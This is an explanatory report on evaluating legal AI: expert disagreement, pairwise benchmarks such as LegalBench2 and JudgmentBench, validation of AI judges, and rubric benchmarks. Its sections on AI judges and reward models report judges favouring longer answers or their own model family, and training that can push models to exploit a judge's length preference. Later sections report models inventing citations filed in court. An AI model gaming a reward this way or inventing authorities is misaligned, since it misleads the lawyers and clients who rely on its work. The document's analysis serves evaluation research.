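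Lawyers disagree even about questions with a yes-or-no answer. For *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) asked senior lawyers, junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers whether ten procurement contracts met a list of standards. They measured agreement within each group by Cronbach's alpha, which reaches 1 when everyone's answers rise and fall together. Agreement was lowest among the senior lawyers, at 0.719, compared with 0.765 for the junior lawyers and 1 for the outsourced reviewers.

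It is tempting to conclude that lawyers diverge as they gain experience, but Cronbach's alpha also depends on the size of the group. If raters' answers vary by similar amounts, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}},$$

where k is the number of raters and r̄ the average correlation between two of them. With an average correlation of 0.46, three raters have an alpha of 0.72 and four have an alpha of 0.77. One extra junior lawyer could therefore account for the whole gap between juniors and seniors. The formula also shows why the seniors' 0.719 is not comparable with the two graduates' kappa of 0.116, which concerns a pair of individuals.

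The outsourced reviewers agreed with each other perfectly but missed about 18% of the issues that the senior lawyers had identified. Since they all gave the same answers, they presumably all missed the same issues. Martin and colleagues took the senior lawyers' majority view as the correct answer, although the senior lawyers had the lowest agreement of any group.

Exam graders also differ. In *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), three experts with Swiss law degrees independently scored the same 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. The average correlation was 0.70, but weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.49. Differences in strictness may explain part of that gap, because a grader who always gives two points less than a colleague lowers kappa without affecting the correlation.

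Pairwise comparisons would remove such differences in strictness. If the scores follow a bell curve, two graders whose scores have a correlation of 0.70 would put two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 75% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.70)/π). This is well above the graduates' 55.6%, probably because the exam answers varied more in quality.

Experts can also disagree about whether an AI model's answer is better than a human reference answer. For *LAiW*, a benchmark for Chinese law, Dai, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked legal experts to choose between the two. When the task was to write a court's reasoning, experts preferred the model Fuzi-Mingcha's answers 65% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, apparently across experts. Those figures would result if, for example, one expert preferred the model's answer in 30% of cases and another did in 100%.

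Across the six models tested, the standard deviations were on average about twice as large for court reasoning as for answers to legal questions from the public. The experts judged court reasoning on accuracy and completeness, and the answers to the public on fluency and ease of understanding. They may have found fluency easier to agree on. However, an expert who admires the reference answers will mark down every model, which lowers all the win rates without changing the ranking. The large standard deviations therefore do not establish that the experts ranked the models differently.

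The most cited evidence on disagreement among senior lawyers is a small pilot by Ma, Waldon and Nyarko (2023), in *Conceptual Questions in Developing Expert-Annotated Data*. They found that even the most highly trained experts differed considerably in how coherent they found bespoke contracts. Ranjan and Ma rely on this pilot for their claim that senior attorneys rarely reach the same conclusions in legal analysis, but it is weak evidence for such a general claim.

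### Why lawyers disagree

Some disagreements come from mistakes, as when a lawyer skims a memo and misses that it relies on a repealed statute. Others arise because the two answers are about equally good, and a careful lawyer might choose either on a different day. Lawyers also disagree because they have different specialisms and clients. A litigator may want every counter-argument, while an in-house counsel wants a recommendation in the first line. Even lawyers with the same job and client may disagree about what good lawyering is, for instance whether a memo should predict the outcome when the law is unsettled.

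The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Giving lawyers more time should reduce mistakes, and if two answers are equally good, a tie is the correct result. If lawyers in different specialisms prefer different answers, each specialism needs its own ranking. Where lawyers disagree about what good lawyering is, more votes will show which view is more common, but not which is right. Ranjan and Ma value this variety, but accept that it may prevent others from exactly replicating results from individual lawyers and firms.

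Researchers can separate unsteady votes from settled differences by asking lawyers to judge some pairs twice, a few weeks apart. Let R be how often a lawyer repeats their own choice. Suppose both lawyers have a settled preference in every pair and are equally steady, and that their settled preferences coincide in a share s of the pairs. They will then agree with each other at a rate of

$$A = sR + (1-s)(1-R).$$

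The table applies this to the two graduates, who agreed in 55.6% of pairs.

| If each graduate repeated their own choice in | Their settled preferences coincide in |
|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 56% of pairs |
| 68% | 65% |
| 58% | 85% |
| 56% | 100% |

The graduates could thus have consistently held opposite views on 44% of the pairs, or on none. Suttle and Lillis report no repeat votes that would show which. They ran a similar check on the AI judges by reversing the order of the parties and their arguments, which changed the decision in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Twelve JudgmentBench attorneys returned to pairs they had already judged, but Yang and colleagues had rewritten one of the answers by then.

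A lawyer may change their vote out of carelessness or because the answers are nearly equal. Researchers can tell which by including a few pairs in which one answer contains a serious planted error. A careless lawyer will sometimes choose the flawed answer, but a careful one will not, even if they find the other pairs close.

It also helps to ask how certain each lawyer is. *Annotators-in-the-loop* (Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues) proposes a procedure for labelling Italian case law that takes annotators' certainty into account and tries to improve it through negotiation. If a lawyer changes their vote after a colleague points out a repealed statute, the original vote was probably an oversight. But a junior lawyer may simply give way to a partner, so researchers should keep the votes from before the discussion.

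To detect the effect of specialism, researchers need several lawyers from each specialism, such as litigation and transactional work, to judge the same pairs of documents. They can then check whether lawyers agree more often within their own group than across groups. To test the effect of clients, they can tell all the lawyers who the reader is. If agreement rises once the lawyers know that a memo is for a general counsel who must decide today, they had probably been imagining different readers. The two graduates had a similar difficulty, because they had to guess what would persuade a judge in cases where the real judges had disagreed.

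Written reasons can reveal differences that votes cannot. In another part of their study, Suttle and Lillis had two research assistants count the separate arguments in each of 50 texts. Their counts matched for only one text. Suttle and Lillis found that one assistant seemed to be using a broader definition of an argument and consistently counted fewer. Both assistants may have worked carefully, and a clearer definition would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

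The reasons lawyers give can help explain why their preferences differ. If two lawyers choose different memos and both write "more thorough", they may define thoroughness differently. If one writes "more thorough" and the other "shorter", they want different things from a memo. These reasons are imperfect evidence, since a lawyer may choose on instinct and think of a justification afterwards.

### How a majority ranking can hide two camps

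Suppose 100 lawyers compare three systems, X, Y and Z. Sixty prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the other 40 rank them in the opposite order.

| System | Rank among the 60 | Rank among the 40 | Share of all its comparisons won | Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 60% | 1547 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1500 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 40% | 1453 |

The published ranking would be X, Y, Z, and it would look normal. Each of the three match-ups splits 60 to 40, and the Elo scores predict every split to within about three percentage points. But the top-ranked system would be the one that 40 of the lawyers like least. If 11 lawyers from the larger camp had been replaced with 11 from the smaller one, the ranking would have been reversed.

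An overall agreement figure does not reveal the camps either. Two of these lawyers chosen at random would agree about 52% of the time. The rate would be the same if there were no camps and every lawyer had a 60% chance of choosing the higher-ranked system.

The difference is visible only when each lawyer's votes are read together. With two camps, everyone who chooses X over Y also chooses Y over Z, and everyone repeats their choices when asked again. Without camps, a lawyer's vote on X and Y doesn't help predict their vote on Y and Z, and lawyers repeat their choices only 52% of the time.

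Real groups of like-minded lawyers would be less clearly divided, and researchers who sort lawyers by their votes can easily find groups that arise only by chance, especially if each lawyer has judged just a few pairs. It is safer to define the groups beforehand, for example by practice area, or to check that groups found in one set of votes also predict the votes in another.

Either check requires the individual votes, which publishers of legal data have often discarded. *I beg to differ* (2023), a review of how such data sets handle disagreement, found that the creators of every one it analysed had removed all traces of conflicting labels. In the accompanying publications, they often gave little information about how they had reached a single "gold standard". Yang and colleagues have released JudgmentBench's individual judgments, so other researchers can look for camps among the attorneys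 or calculate a separate ranking for each attorney. A law firm that runs its own comparison can do the same if it records who cast each vote and which practice group they belong to.

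## LegalBench2 and AI judges that predict attorneys' preferences

LegalBench2, a project led by Neel Guha, aims in part to rank AI systems for individual attorneys. Guha recently finished a doctorate and a law degree at Stanford and now teaches at Columbia Law School, according to Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*. The original LegalBench, from 2023, tested AI models on 162 legal reasoning tasks, and evaluators scored the responses against set labels or reference answers. *LegalBench2*, an abstract from September 2026, turns to work that can be better or worse without being right or wrong, and about which experts may reasonably disagree. The tasks come from transactions, litigation, legal education, civil legal aid, arbitration and other fields. For each task, several attorneys compare pairs of responses.

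The project's main purpose is to test AI judges. A judge reads the task, any accompanying documents and two responses, then predicts which response an expert attorney would prefer. If its predictions are accurate enough, developers can use it to compare thousands of answers that attorneys don't have time to read.

As of early December 2026, LegalBench2 does not seem to have released its data, a full paper or any results. The project's page, LegalBench V2, invites lawyers to contribute tasks and documents in return for co-authorship. The project is especially seeking pairs of responses written by attorneys, such as two deposition strategies or two versions of a forum-selection clause. JudgmentBench, by contrast, used only AI-written answers. Human-written pairs would show whether an AI judge recognises good lawyering, but a judge that does well on them could still struggle to choose between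 answers from two leading AI models, which may be much more alike.

### The case-summary example

The project page illustrates the test with a litigator who needs a plain-English summary of a court opinion in no more than 300 words. The litigator wants to know what the court held about personal jurisdiction (its power over a particular defendant), which facts it relied on, and how it limited its reasoning. Response A states the holding accurately, but only after two paragraphs of procedural history. It also leaves out the limits on the court's reasoning and uses unexplained Latin. Response B opens with the holding, identifies the two decisive facts and points out the distinction that narrows the ruling.

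This pair is easy to judge because Response A breaks two explicit instructions, so a rubric would catch most of what is wrong with it. A harder pair would be two summaries that both follow the instructions, one with more about the facts and the other with more about the limits. If six of ten attorneys preferred the first, an AI judge that picked it would match the majority but mispredict the other four.

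### A leaderboard for each attorney

Guha therefore lists personalised leaderboards among the research problems that LegalBench2 opens. The simplest way to make one is to fit the Bradley–Terry model to a single attorney's votes, but one person rarely casts enough of them. An attorney who makes 100 comparisons among five systems, at five minutes each, will spend more than eight hours. Each system will then appear in 40 comparisons, and its rating will have a margin of error of roughly ±110 Elo points, which is too wide to separate most leading systems.

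An AI judge could use those 100 votes to predict how the attorney would vote on many more comparisons. Evaluators would hold back some of the attorney's votes and test whether the personalised judge predicts them better than a judge based only on what most attorneys prefer. If it doesn't, the personal leaderboard reflects the attorney's preferences no better than the general one does.

Even an excellent AI judge will not predict every vote, because attorneys are not perfectly consistent. If an attorney votes against their own settled preferences 20% of the time, a judge that always predicted those preferences correctly would match only 80% of the votes.

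### How to validate an AI judge

Researchers usually compare an AI judge with the majority of human raters. To find out whether it does as well as a person, they also need to measure how often each rater matches the majority of the other raters. Including the rater's own vote would inflate the result. For example, three people tossing coins would each match a majority that included them 75% of the time, but with their own votes removed, the figure drops to the 50% expected by chance.

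Suppose five professors compare the same two answers. P, Q and R choose answer A, while S and T choose B. To assess S, the researchers set aside S's vote, which leaves three votes for A and one for B. S disagrees with this majority, and an AI judge that chose A agrees with it. When the researchers assess P, the other votes are tied two to two, so they drop the pair for P. After repeating this over all the pairs, they calculate how often each professor agreed with the majority, as a percentage, and how often the AI judge did on the same pairs.

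Another standard is how often two people agree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a different task, labelling the philosophy behind 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it followed a law's text or its purpose. Two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, and leading AI models agreed with the annotators about as often. The models also had trouble where the annotators disagreed. On the question that most divided the annotators, two annotators agreed 51% of the time, while a model agreed with an annotator 48% of the time. The models also chose "unknown" more often when the annotators were split.

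An AI judge's agreement with human experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models write appeal judgments, checked its AI judge against four legal experts on 50 cases. The kappa on a categorical prediction was 0.452, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar figure among their annotators, 0.474, as moderate. A kappa of 0.452 would be a good result for the judge if the four experts agreed with each other at about 0.45, but a bad one if they agreed at 0.8.

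Doing as well as a typical rater is also easier than it sounds. If 70% of attorneys prefer the same answer in each pair, two randomly chosen attorneys will agree 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with them 70% of the time. It can do this without understanding the law better than the attorneys do, as long as it can predict the popular choice. In the earlier example of 100 lawyers in two camps, such a judge would match every vote of the 60 lawyers in the larger camp and none of the votes of the other 40, yet it would get a perfect score on the leave-one-out test.

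### Llama-4 Maverick and the contracts professors

Salinas and colleagues ran the leave-one-out test on Llama-4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, using the 754 pairs of answers judged by their 16 contracts professors. They told the model to act as an experienced contracts professor, to weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a student about equally, and to ignore signs that a machine had written an answer. They excluded about 14% of each professor's pairs because of ties or missing votes. On the remaining pairs, Maverick matched the majority about as often as the most typical professor did, and more often than most of the others.

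However, a much cruder judge that always picked the AI answer might also have passed. The professors chose the AI answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time. If three other professors voted on each such pair, independently and at that rate, the majority would favour the AI answer in 84% of pairs. The crude judge would therefore match the majority 84% of the time, compared with 67% for a typical professor. Maverick may well have used a more sophisticated method, but the test needs the crude judge as a baseline to show how much better Maverick performs.

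Always picking the AI answer doesn't help compare AI models with each other, which is mostly how the researchers then used Maverick. The professors had compared only two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, and the published validation combines those comparisons with ones involving professors' answers. Maverick did rank NotebookLM well below Gemini, as the professors had.

Maverick judged 42,652 pairs, nearly 15 times as many as the professors. At 45 seconds each, people would have needed about 530 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The professors as a group ranked last, below even the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly better with reasoning on than off. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Google may have stopped tuning its models for teaching, though a quirk in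 how Maverick judges answers could produce the same result. A commercial AI tutor that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and has access to the casebook also ranked well below the ordinary version.

The confidence intervals in this ranking treat each of Maverick's verdicts as separate evidence, but the verdicts all come from one judge and concern the same 40 questions. More verdicts from Maverick would not correct the mistakes it makes consistently. Salinas and colleagues seem right to be reasonably confident in the broad pattern and less confident in the order of closely ranked models.

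### JudgmentBench's eight AI judges

Yang and colleagues gave eight AI judges the attorneys' tasks in JudgmentBench. All eight matched the intended order more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each answer with a rubric. Their accuracy in comparisons ranged from 60% for GPT-5.4 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.8, and six of them reached about 80% or higher, compared with 66.9% for the attorneys.

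Recovering the intended order and predicting attorneys' votes are different goals, so the high scores of most of these judges don't show that they are better than attorneys, or even good substitutes for them. A judge that predicted every attorney's vote would match the intended order only 66.9% of the time, as the attorneys did, so any judge that scores much higher must sometimes disagree with them.

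The table's third column gives the highest rate at which each judge could agree with the attorneys' individual votes, given its score in the second column. The last column gives the rate of agreement if the judge's departures from the intended order were unrelated to the attorneys' departures.

| Judge | Matches intended order | Highest possible agreement with attorneys | Agreement if departures are unrelated |
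|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 99.3% | 68% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 78% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 82% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 85% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 97% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 93% | 53% |

The first row is a hypothetical program that picks the answer with more words. Because the better answer was nearly always the longer one, this program would recover the intended order more often than any of the eight AI judges. It would also agree with about two thirds of the attorneys' votes. An AI judge therefore has to agree with more than 67% of individual votes before its score is evidence that it captures more about attorneys' preferences than word count does.

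Yang and colleagues used a different measure of agreement with attorneys for two of the judges. For each task, they compared the order of the three quality levels in the judge's votes with the order in the attorneys' pooled votes. The average rank correlation was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for GPT-5.4-mini, where 1 means identical orders. These results are poor, but they don't test the difference between the two goals very well, because the attorneys' pooled order was almost the same as the intended one. A judge that failed to match one would also fail to match the other. GPT-5.4's correlation with the intended order was only slightly higher, at 0.421. The stronger judges would probably have come much closer to the attorneys' pooled order, and so would the word counter.

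Surface features such as length predicted the smaller model's votes unusually well, so it may have agreed more closely with the attorneys partly because it also favored long answers. The length-reversed pairs would be a good test of this. Attorneys' rate of choosing the excellent answer fell from 70% to 44% when length was reversed. A judge that predicts attorneys should show a similar drop, while one that only counted words would fall from nearly 100% to zero and one that ignored length would not change.

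The instructions may also matter. When Yang and colleagues first checked their quality levels, GPT-5.4 chose the better answer in 68% of 200 pairs from adjacent levels. They had told it to judge as a senior lawyer and not to reward wordiness for its own sake, and had allowed ties. In the main comparison, with a shorter prompt and no ties, it chose the better answer only 60% of the time, even though that set included pairs of excellent and intermediate answers, which differ more in quality. A validation result applies only to the model and prompt tested, so changing either calls for a new check.

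GPT-5.4 had particular trouble with rubrics, scoring excellent answers lowest on average because it deducted more points from them. From intermediate to good to excellent answers, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. When the researchers ignored the deductions, the share of tasks on which it ranked excellent above intermediate rose from 37% to 83%. Ignoring deductions had barely changed the attorneys' rubric scores. GPT-5.4 seems to have deducted more from the better answers because they were longer and gave it more to criticize.

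### Position, length and model family

Some AI judges favour whichever answer comes first. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 20% of pairs, and would otherwise match attorneys 70% of the time, its agreement falls to 66%. This bias is fairly easy to deal with. An AI judge, unlike an attorney, won't remember the first reading, so researchers can show it the same pair in the opposite order and count a changed verdict as a tie.

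An AI judge's preference for longer answers is harder to detect when the human raters share it. The contracts professors favoured longer answers, so an AI judge that did the same would look well aligned with them regardless of how well it could assess contract law.

AI judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Salinas and colleagues largely avoided this by choosing a judge from Meta, which had no model in their ranking. In JudgmentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer, so no judge could favour one company's answers over another's. But Claude judges may have had a subtler advantage, since their standard for "excellent" may be similar to the one Opus used when writing the answers.

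*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) shows how difficult it is to prove this bias. Four AI models answered 50 questions that Bangladeshis had posted in a Facebook group for legal help. Gemini 2.5 Pro and practising lawyers scored the answers separately.

| Model | Average score from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average score from lawyers |
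|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.61 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.18 | 3.38 |

The AI judge ranked Gemini, a model from its own family, first, while the lawyers ranked it second. Gemini's lead in the judge's scores could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence of family bias. The lawyers' preference for GPT-4.1 Mini over Gemini was clearer, at least in a test that compared the two models question by question. They found GPT-4.1 Mini's answers much easier to understand and more complete, while the judge scored the two models almost equally on completeness. A judge that misses qualities lawyers notice could produce these results without being biased toward its own family. Scoring the same answers with judges from two other companies would help distinguish between these explanations.

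The AI judge would have been good enough for a firm that only wanted to rule out the weakest models, because both sets of scores put DeepSeek and Llama at the bottom. It failed on the choice between the top two models, which is usually where a buyer needs help.

### Training a model on an AI judge

In the abstract, Guha also proposes using validated judges in post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. The model writes several answers to a task, the judge picks the better ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. Developers often do this with a reward model, which scores each answer and gives the preferred one in a pair the higher score.

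In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built reward models for the narrower purpose of favouring responses that stick to the supplied sources and decline to answer when those sources are insufficient. They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of passages, three of which lacked the passage that answered it. Four AI models wrote 2,400 responses, and an AI judge labelled them for faithfulness to the sources, correctness and completeness. A fixed rule turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs.

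No lawyer voted on these pairs. When the researchers rebuilt them from other AI judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. So the AI judges were consistent with one another, but they could all misunderstand Victorian law in the same way. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge this and call for checks by legal experts.

Length caused trouble here too, but by favoring short answers such as "The context is insufficient," which is often the right one. A common way to score an answer is to add up the log probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. These are negative, so every extra token lowers the total. A 20-token answer averaging −0.5 per token scores −10, while a 200-token answer averaging −0.2 scores −40, even though the longer answer's tokens are more likely on average. On their legal test, the researchers divided the total by the answer's length to avoid this.

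Franzone and colleagues also rewrote refusals and losing answers so that the two answers in each training pair were closer in length. Before training, one small model picked the preferred answer 59.3% of the time. Training on the original legal pairs raised this to 61.9%, while training on the length-balanced pairs raised it to 81.8%. The legal content was much the same in both sets, so the model had apparently learned much more about length than about law from the original pairs. They did not test whether the trained models write better legal answers.

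Training can also exaggerate a preference that the judge has predicted correctly. Under direct preference optimisation, the method they used, and under similar methods, a fully trained model would in theory choose between two kinds of answer, A and B, at odds of

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

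Here π is the Bradley–Terry strength of each kind of answer, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its old behaviour. Suppose the untrained model writes long and short memos equally often, and 60% of attorneys prefer long ones while 40% prefer short ones. The ratio of strengths, long to short, is then 1.5.

| β | Long memos after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

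With β at 0.1, if 60% of attorneys prefer long memos and 40% prefer short ones, the model almost never writes a short memo. The judge predicts the group's preferences correctly, but 40% of the attorneys get the kind of memo they like less nearly every time. Real training usually stops short of this limit, though it pushes the model in the same direction. A judge that wrongly favours length would have the same effect even if attorneys didn't prefer long memos.

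Training a separate judge for each group would avoid some of this. Salinas and colleagues suggest that law schools could fit small preference models to the standards of a single course or professor and use them to adjust an AI tutor. A law firm could do the same for its litigators and its deal lawyers, if each group cast enough votes.

A model trained with the judge also produces answers unlike the ones on which researchers validated the judge. If the model has learned to write 3,000-word memos because the judge scores them highly, validation on 1,000-word memos is weak evidence that attorneys still agree with the judge. The judge's scores will keep rising whether or not they do. Developers therefore need attorneys to vote on the new model's answers, and should not rank the finished model with the same judge that trained it.

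## What a preference ranking misses in legal practice

Even an AI judge that predicted every attorney's vote would only show which of two answers attorneys prefer. A lawyer who relies on an answer also needs to know whether the cases it cites exist and whether following it will help the client. Some evaluators test for this by scoring each answer against a fixed standard. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models and products, has published several such evaluations of legal work.

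### Legal research scored against reference answers

In July 2025, Vals AI asked ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 questions about US law. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Large law firms had supplied the questions, along with reference answers and the sources a good response should cite. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who had produced it.

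Vals AI's *VLAIR* weighted accuracy at 50%, the quality of sources at 40%, and clarity and presentation at 10%. The AI products averaged between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. The specialised products were no more accurate than ChatGPT (both averaged 80%), but they scored six points higher on sources.

The AI products did better than the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of nine points. Those margins would imply an overall gap of about 21 points, but the published totals show a gap of five to nine points, so at least one of the margins probably describes a narrower set of questions.

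Vals AI thinks the lawyers scored lower partly because their answers were shorter and more commercial, and so left out parts of the reference answer. But the lawyers understood some questions better than the AI products did. One question was about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%, while the AI products scored between 3% and 80%, partly because some took it to be about real estate. A voter who didn't know the terms might well have chosen a fluent answer about the wrong area of law.

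An average score can still hide a serious error. Under Vals AI's criteria, a response that cites some of the right sources along with erroneous ones gets one point out of three for sources. If it is otherwise perfect, its total is

$$50 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 40 + 10 \approx 73\%,$$

which is higher than the lawyers' average. An answer with an invented case in it could therefore look like a good one.

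Buyers also learn nothing from the study about the best-known research products. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider pointed out in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were absent. Guha, Zhang and colleagues complain in *There is no free benchmark* (2025) that little information exists about the performance of widely marketed legal AI tools.

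Harvey did take part in an earlier Vals AI study, the February 2025 *Vals Legal AI Report*, which tested four products on seven tasks such as summarising documents and marking up contracts. Harvey led, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. On those tasks, accuracy scores therefore agree with Harvey's own preference results.

### Legal help for the public

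In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a test of 23 AI models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems. It used 252 scenarios involving the law of six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could search the web and ask follow-up questions. An automated evaluator scored each conversation against rubrics written by experts.

*AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the models tested met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre. Most models usually gave a national directory, so a tenant facing eviction would have to work out which listed programme covers their area.

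A pairwise vote could easily miss a flaw that both answers share. If both give the same national directory, the referral can't affect the vote, and the lawyer will choose the answer with the better explanation. A ranking also puts one model first even if none is good enough. In Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* results, that model led the 23 tested with 76.4%, below the 80% threshold Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

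The test has gaps too. GPT-5 is probably better than most people in distress at describing a legal problem, and the scores do not measure whether anyone would have obtained a lawyer or resolved a dispute. Even someone referred correctly may not get help. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study in which US legal-aid organisations turned away 49% of requests.

### Harvey's reported score on Singapore law

The result that seems to contradict Harvey's preference figures most sharply comes from a benchmark of Singapore legal AI. *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, an anonymous post on the Legally India forum, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 39.2% and the legal product Lucio second with 27.5%. Harvey scored 7.8%, behind general search tools such as Perplexity.

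The post gives the scores but not the tasks, the scoring method or the product versions, and the forum carries a warning that its content is very likely unverified. The figures are therefore weak evidence about Harvey. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on other legal tests show that the scoring method matters a great deal.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol's score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| BigLaw Bench | 92.7% | Rubric points earned, less deductions |
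| LegalBench | 87.0% | Accuracy on legal reasoning tasks |
| Singapore benchmark (forum post) | 39.2% | Not stated |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 2.5% | Tasks on which it met every criterion |

The first and last figures come from Harvey (2026), and the LegalBench figure comes from Vals AI's *LegalBench* page. A score of 7.8% could mean that Harvey's answers were nearly all useless, or that most were good but missed one of many required points.

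Even if the scores are correct, they are not win rates. If each score is the share of questions a system answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol must have been right and Harvey wrong on at least 31% of questions. Lawyers could still have preferred Harvey's answers on the other 69%. Harvey's 70% figure also comes from 2025 comparisons with other models, on tasks that Harvey chose.

Product versions may also explain some of the gap. Harvey added GPT-5.6 Sol to its product in July 2026, so the benchmark may have compared the new model with a Harvey version that ran on an older one. LawNet AI, the Singapore Academy of Law's research tool, reportedly scored about as badly as Harvey. Its developers first tuned its question-answering function for contract law, according to *Speech by The Honourable Justice Kewk Mean Luck at TechLaw.Fest 2026* (Kewk, 2026). Questions on employment or criminal law would have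 tested that version on work it was not yet built for.

A difference in jurisdiction is the most plausible reason for a real drop in quality. Singapore's law grew out of English law but has departed from it in places. For example, to decide whether someone owed a duty of care in negligence, Singapore's courts apply the test from the Singapore case *Spandeck*, not the English case *Caparo*. A system that handles English law well can give a persuasive answer based on the wrong test, and an English lawyer might vote for it.

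A better-documented test suggests that Singapore law is also hard for general models. For SG-LegalClarify, Scale AI and a Singapore government agency tested 19 models on 1,860 scenarios. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* that the best model met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search and 77.8% with it. The models were particularly weak at recalling the right legal rule, meeting only 56.5% of the criteria for it even with web search.

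Many of the scenarios were deliberately missing a fact needed for the answer. Someone asking about the penalty for speeding, for instance, might not mention the type of vehicle or its speed. Without web search, the models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of these cases. Pairwise voting could make this more common, because a reply that only asks what the person was driving may lose to one that confidently states a penalty.

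### When rare errors outweigh a preference

Suppose lawyers prefer system A to system B in 70% of comparisons, but A invents a legal authority in 3% of its answers and B in 0.5%. The better choice depends on how much a preferred answer is worth and how much harm an invented authority does.

Over 1,000 answers, lawyers would prefer A's answer 700 times and B's 300 times, a net advantage of 400 answers for A. If a preferred answer saves a lawyer ten minutes of editing compared with the other one, and the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, each is worth $50 more. A's advantage is then $20,000. But A also produces 30 answers with invented authorities to B's five. B is the better choice if those 25 extra answers cost more than $20,000 in total, or $800 each. In general, if v is the extra value of a preferred answer, the break-even cost of an invention is

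$$c = \frac{(0.70 - 0.30)\,v}{0.030 - 0.005} = 16v.$$

At $300 an hour, $800 buys less than three hours of a lawyer's time. Explaining a fictitious case to a judge would cost more than that, even without a fine or a lost client.

Checking citations makes A more attractive. If the firm catches an invented citation before anyone relies on it, the error may cost only $75, for the 15 minutes it takes to find a real authority. The table shows how much an uncaught invention must cost before B becomes the better choice.

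| Share of inventions the firm catches | Break-even cost of one it misses |
|---|---|
| None | $800 |
| 90% | about $7,300 |
| 99% | about $72,600 |

A firm that checks its work very thoroughly could reasonably choose A, and a sole practitioner who sometimes files work in a hurry should probably choose B, but the ranking is the same for both.

These calculations assume that the voters did not notice the invented authorities, but the ranking would hardly change even if they noticed every one, because the errors, however serious, are too rare to change many votes. If lawyers otherwise preferred A 70% of the time but always voted against an answer with an invented authority when the other had none, A's win rate would fall only to about 68%.

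### Fabricated citations in court

Such errors reach judges. According to Vals AI's 2025 study, there had been more than 370 reported cases worldwide of practitioners using AI in court submissions that contained hallucinated citations or incorrect legal analysis. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports over four hundred court cases involving fabricated citations or statutes. In a 2026 speech published by the Singapore Judiciary, a judge described a recent example from a bankruptcy court and said that courts in Singapore, India, Canada and the United Kingdom had all seen the problem.

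These counts can't be turned into error rates because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. They also leave out invented authorities that no judge or opponent noticed. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* attributes most of the incidents to consumer chatbots, not commercial legal research platforms, but this may be partly because far more people use chatbots. The figures show that lawyers sometimes fail to catch invented authorities even in work they sign and file, where they have much stronger reasons to check than a volunteer on a voting site.

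The median attorney in JudgmentBench spent about two minutes on a pair, which leaves little chance of catching an invented case. If each answer cites five authorities and looking one up takes a minute, checking the whole pair would take ten minutes, not counting the time to read the answers. A rater who looked up only one of the ten at random would find a single invented case 10% of the time. Specialists would do better in their own field, where an unfamiliar leading case would make them suspicious.

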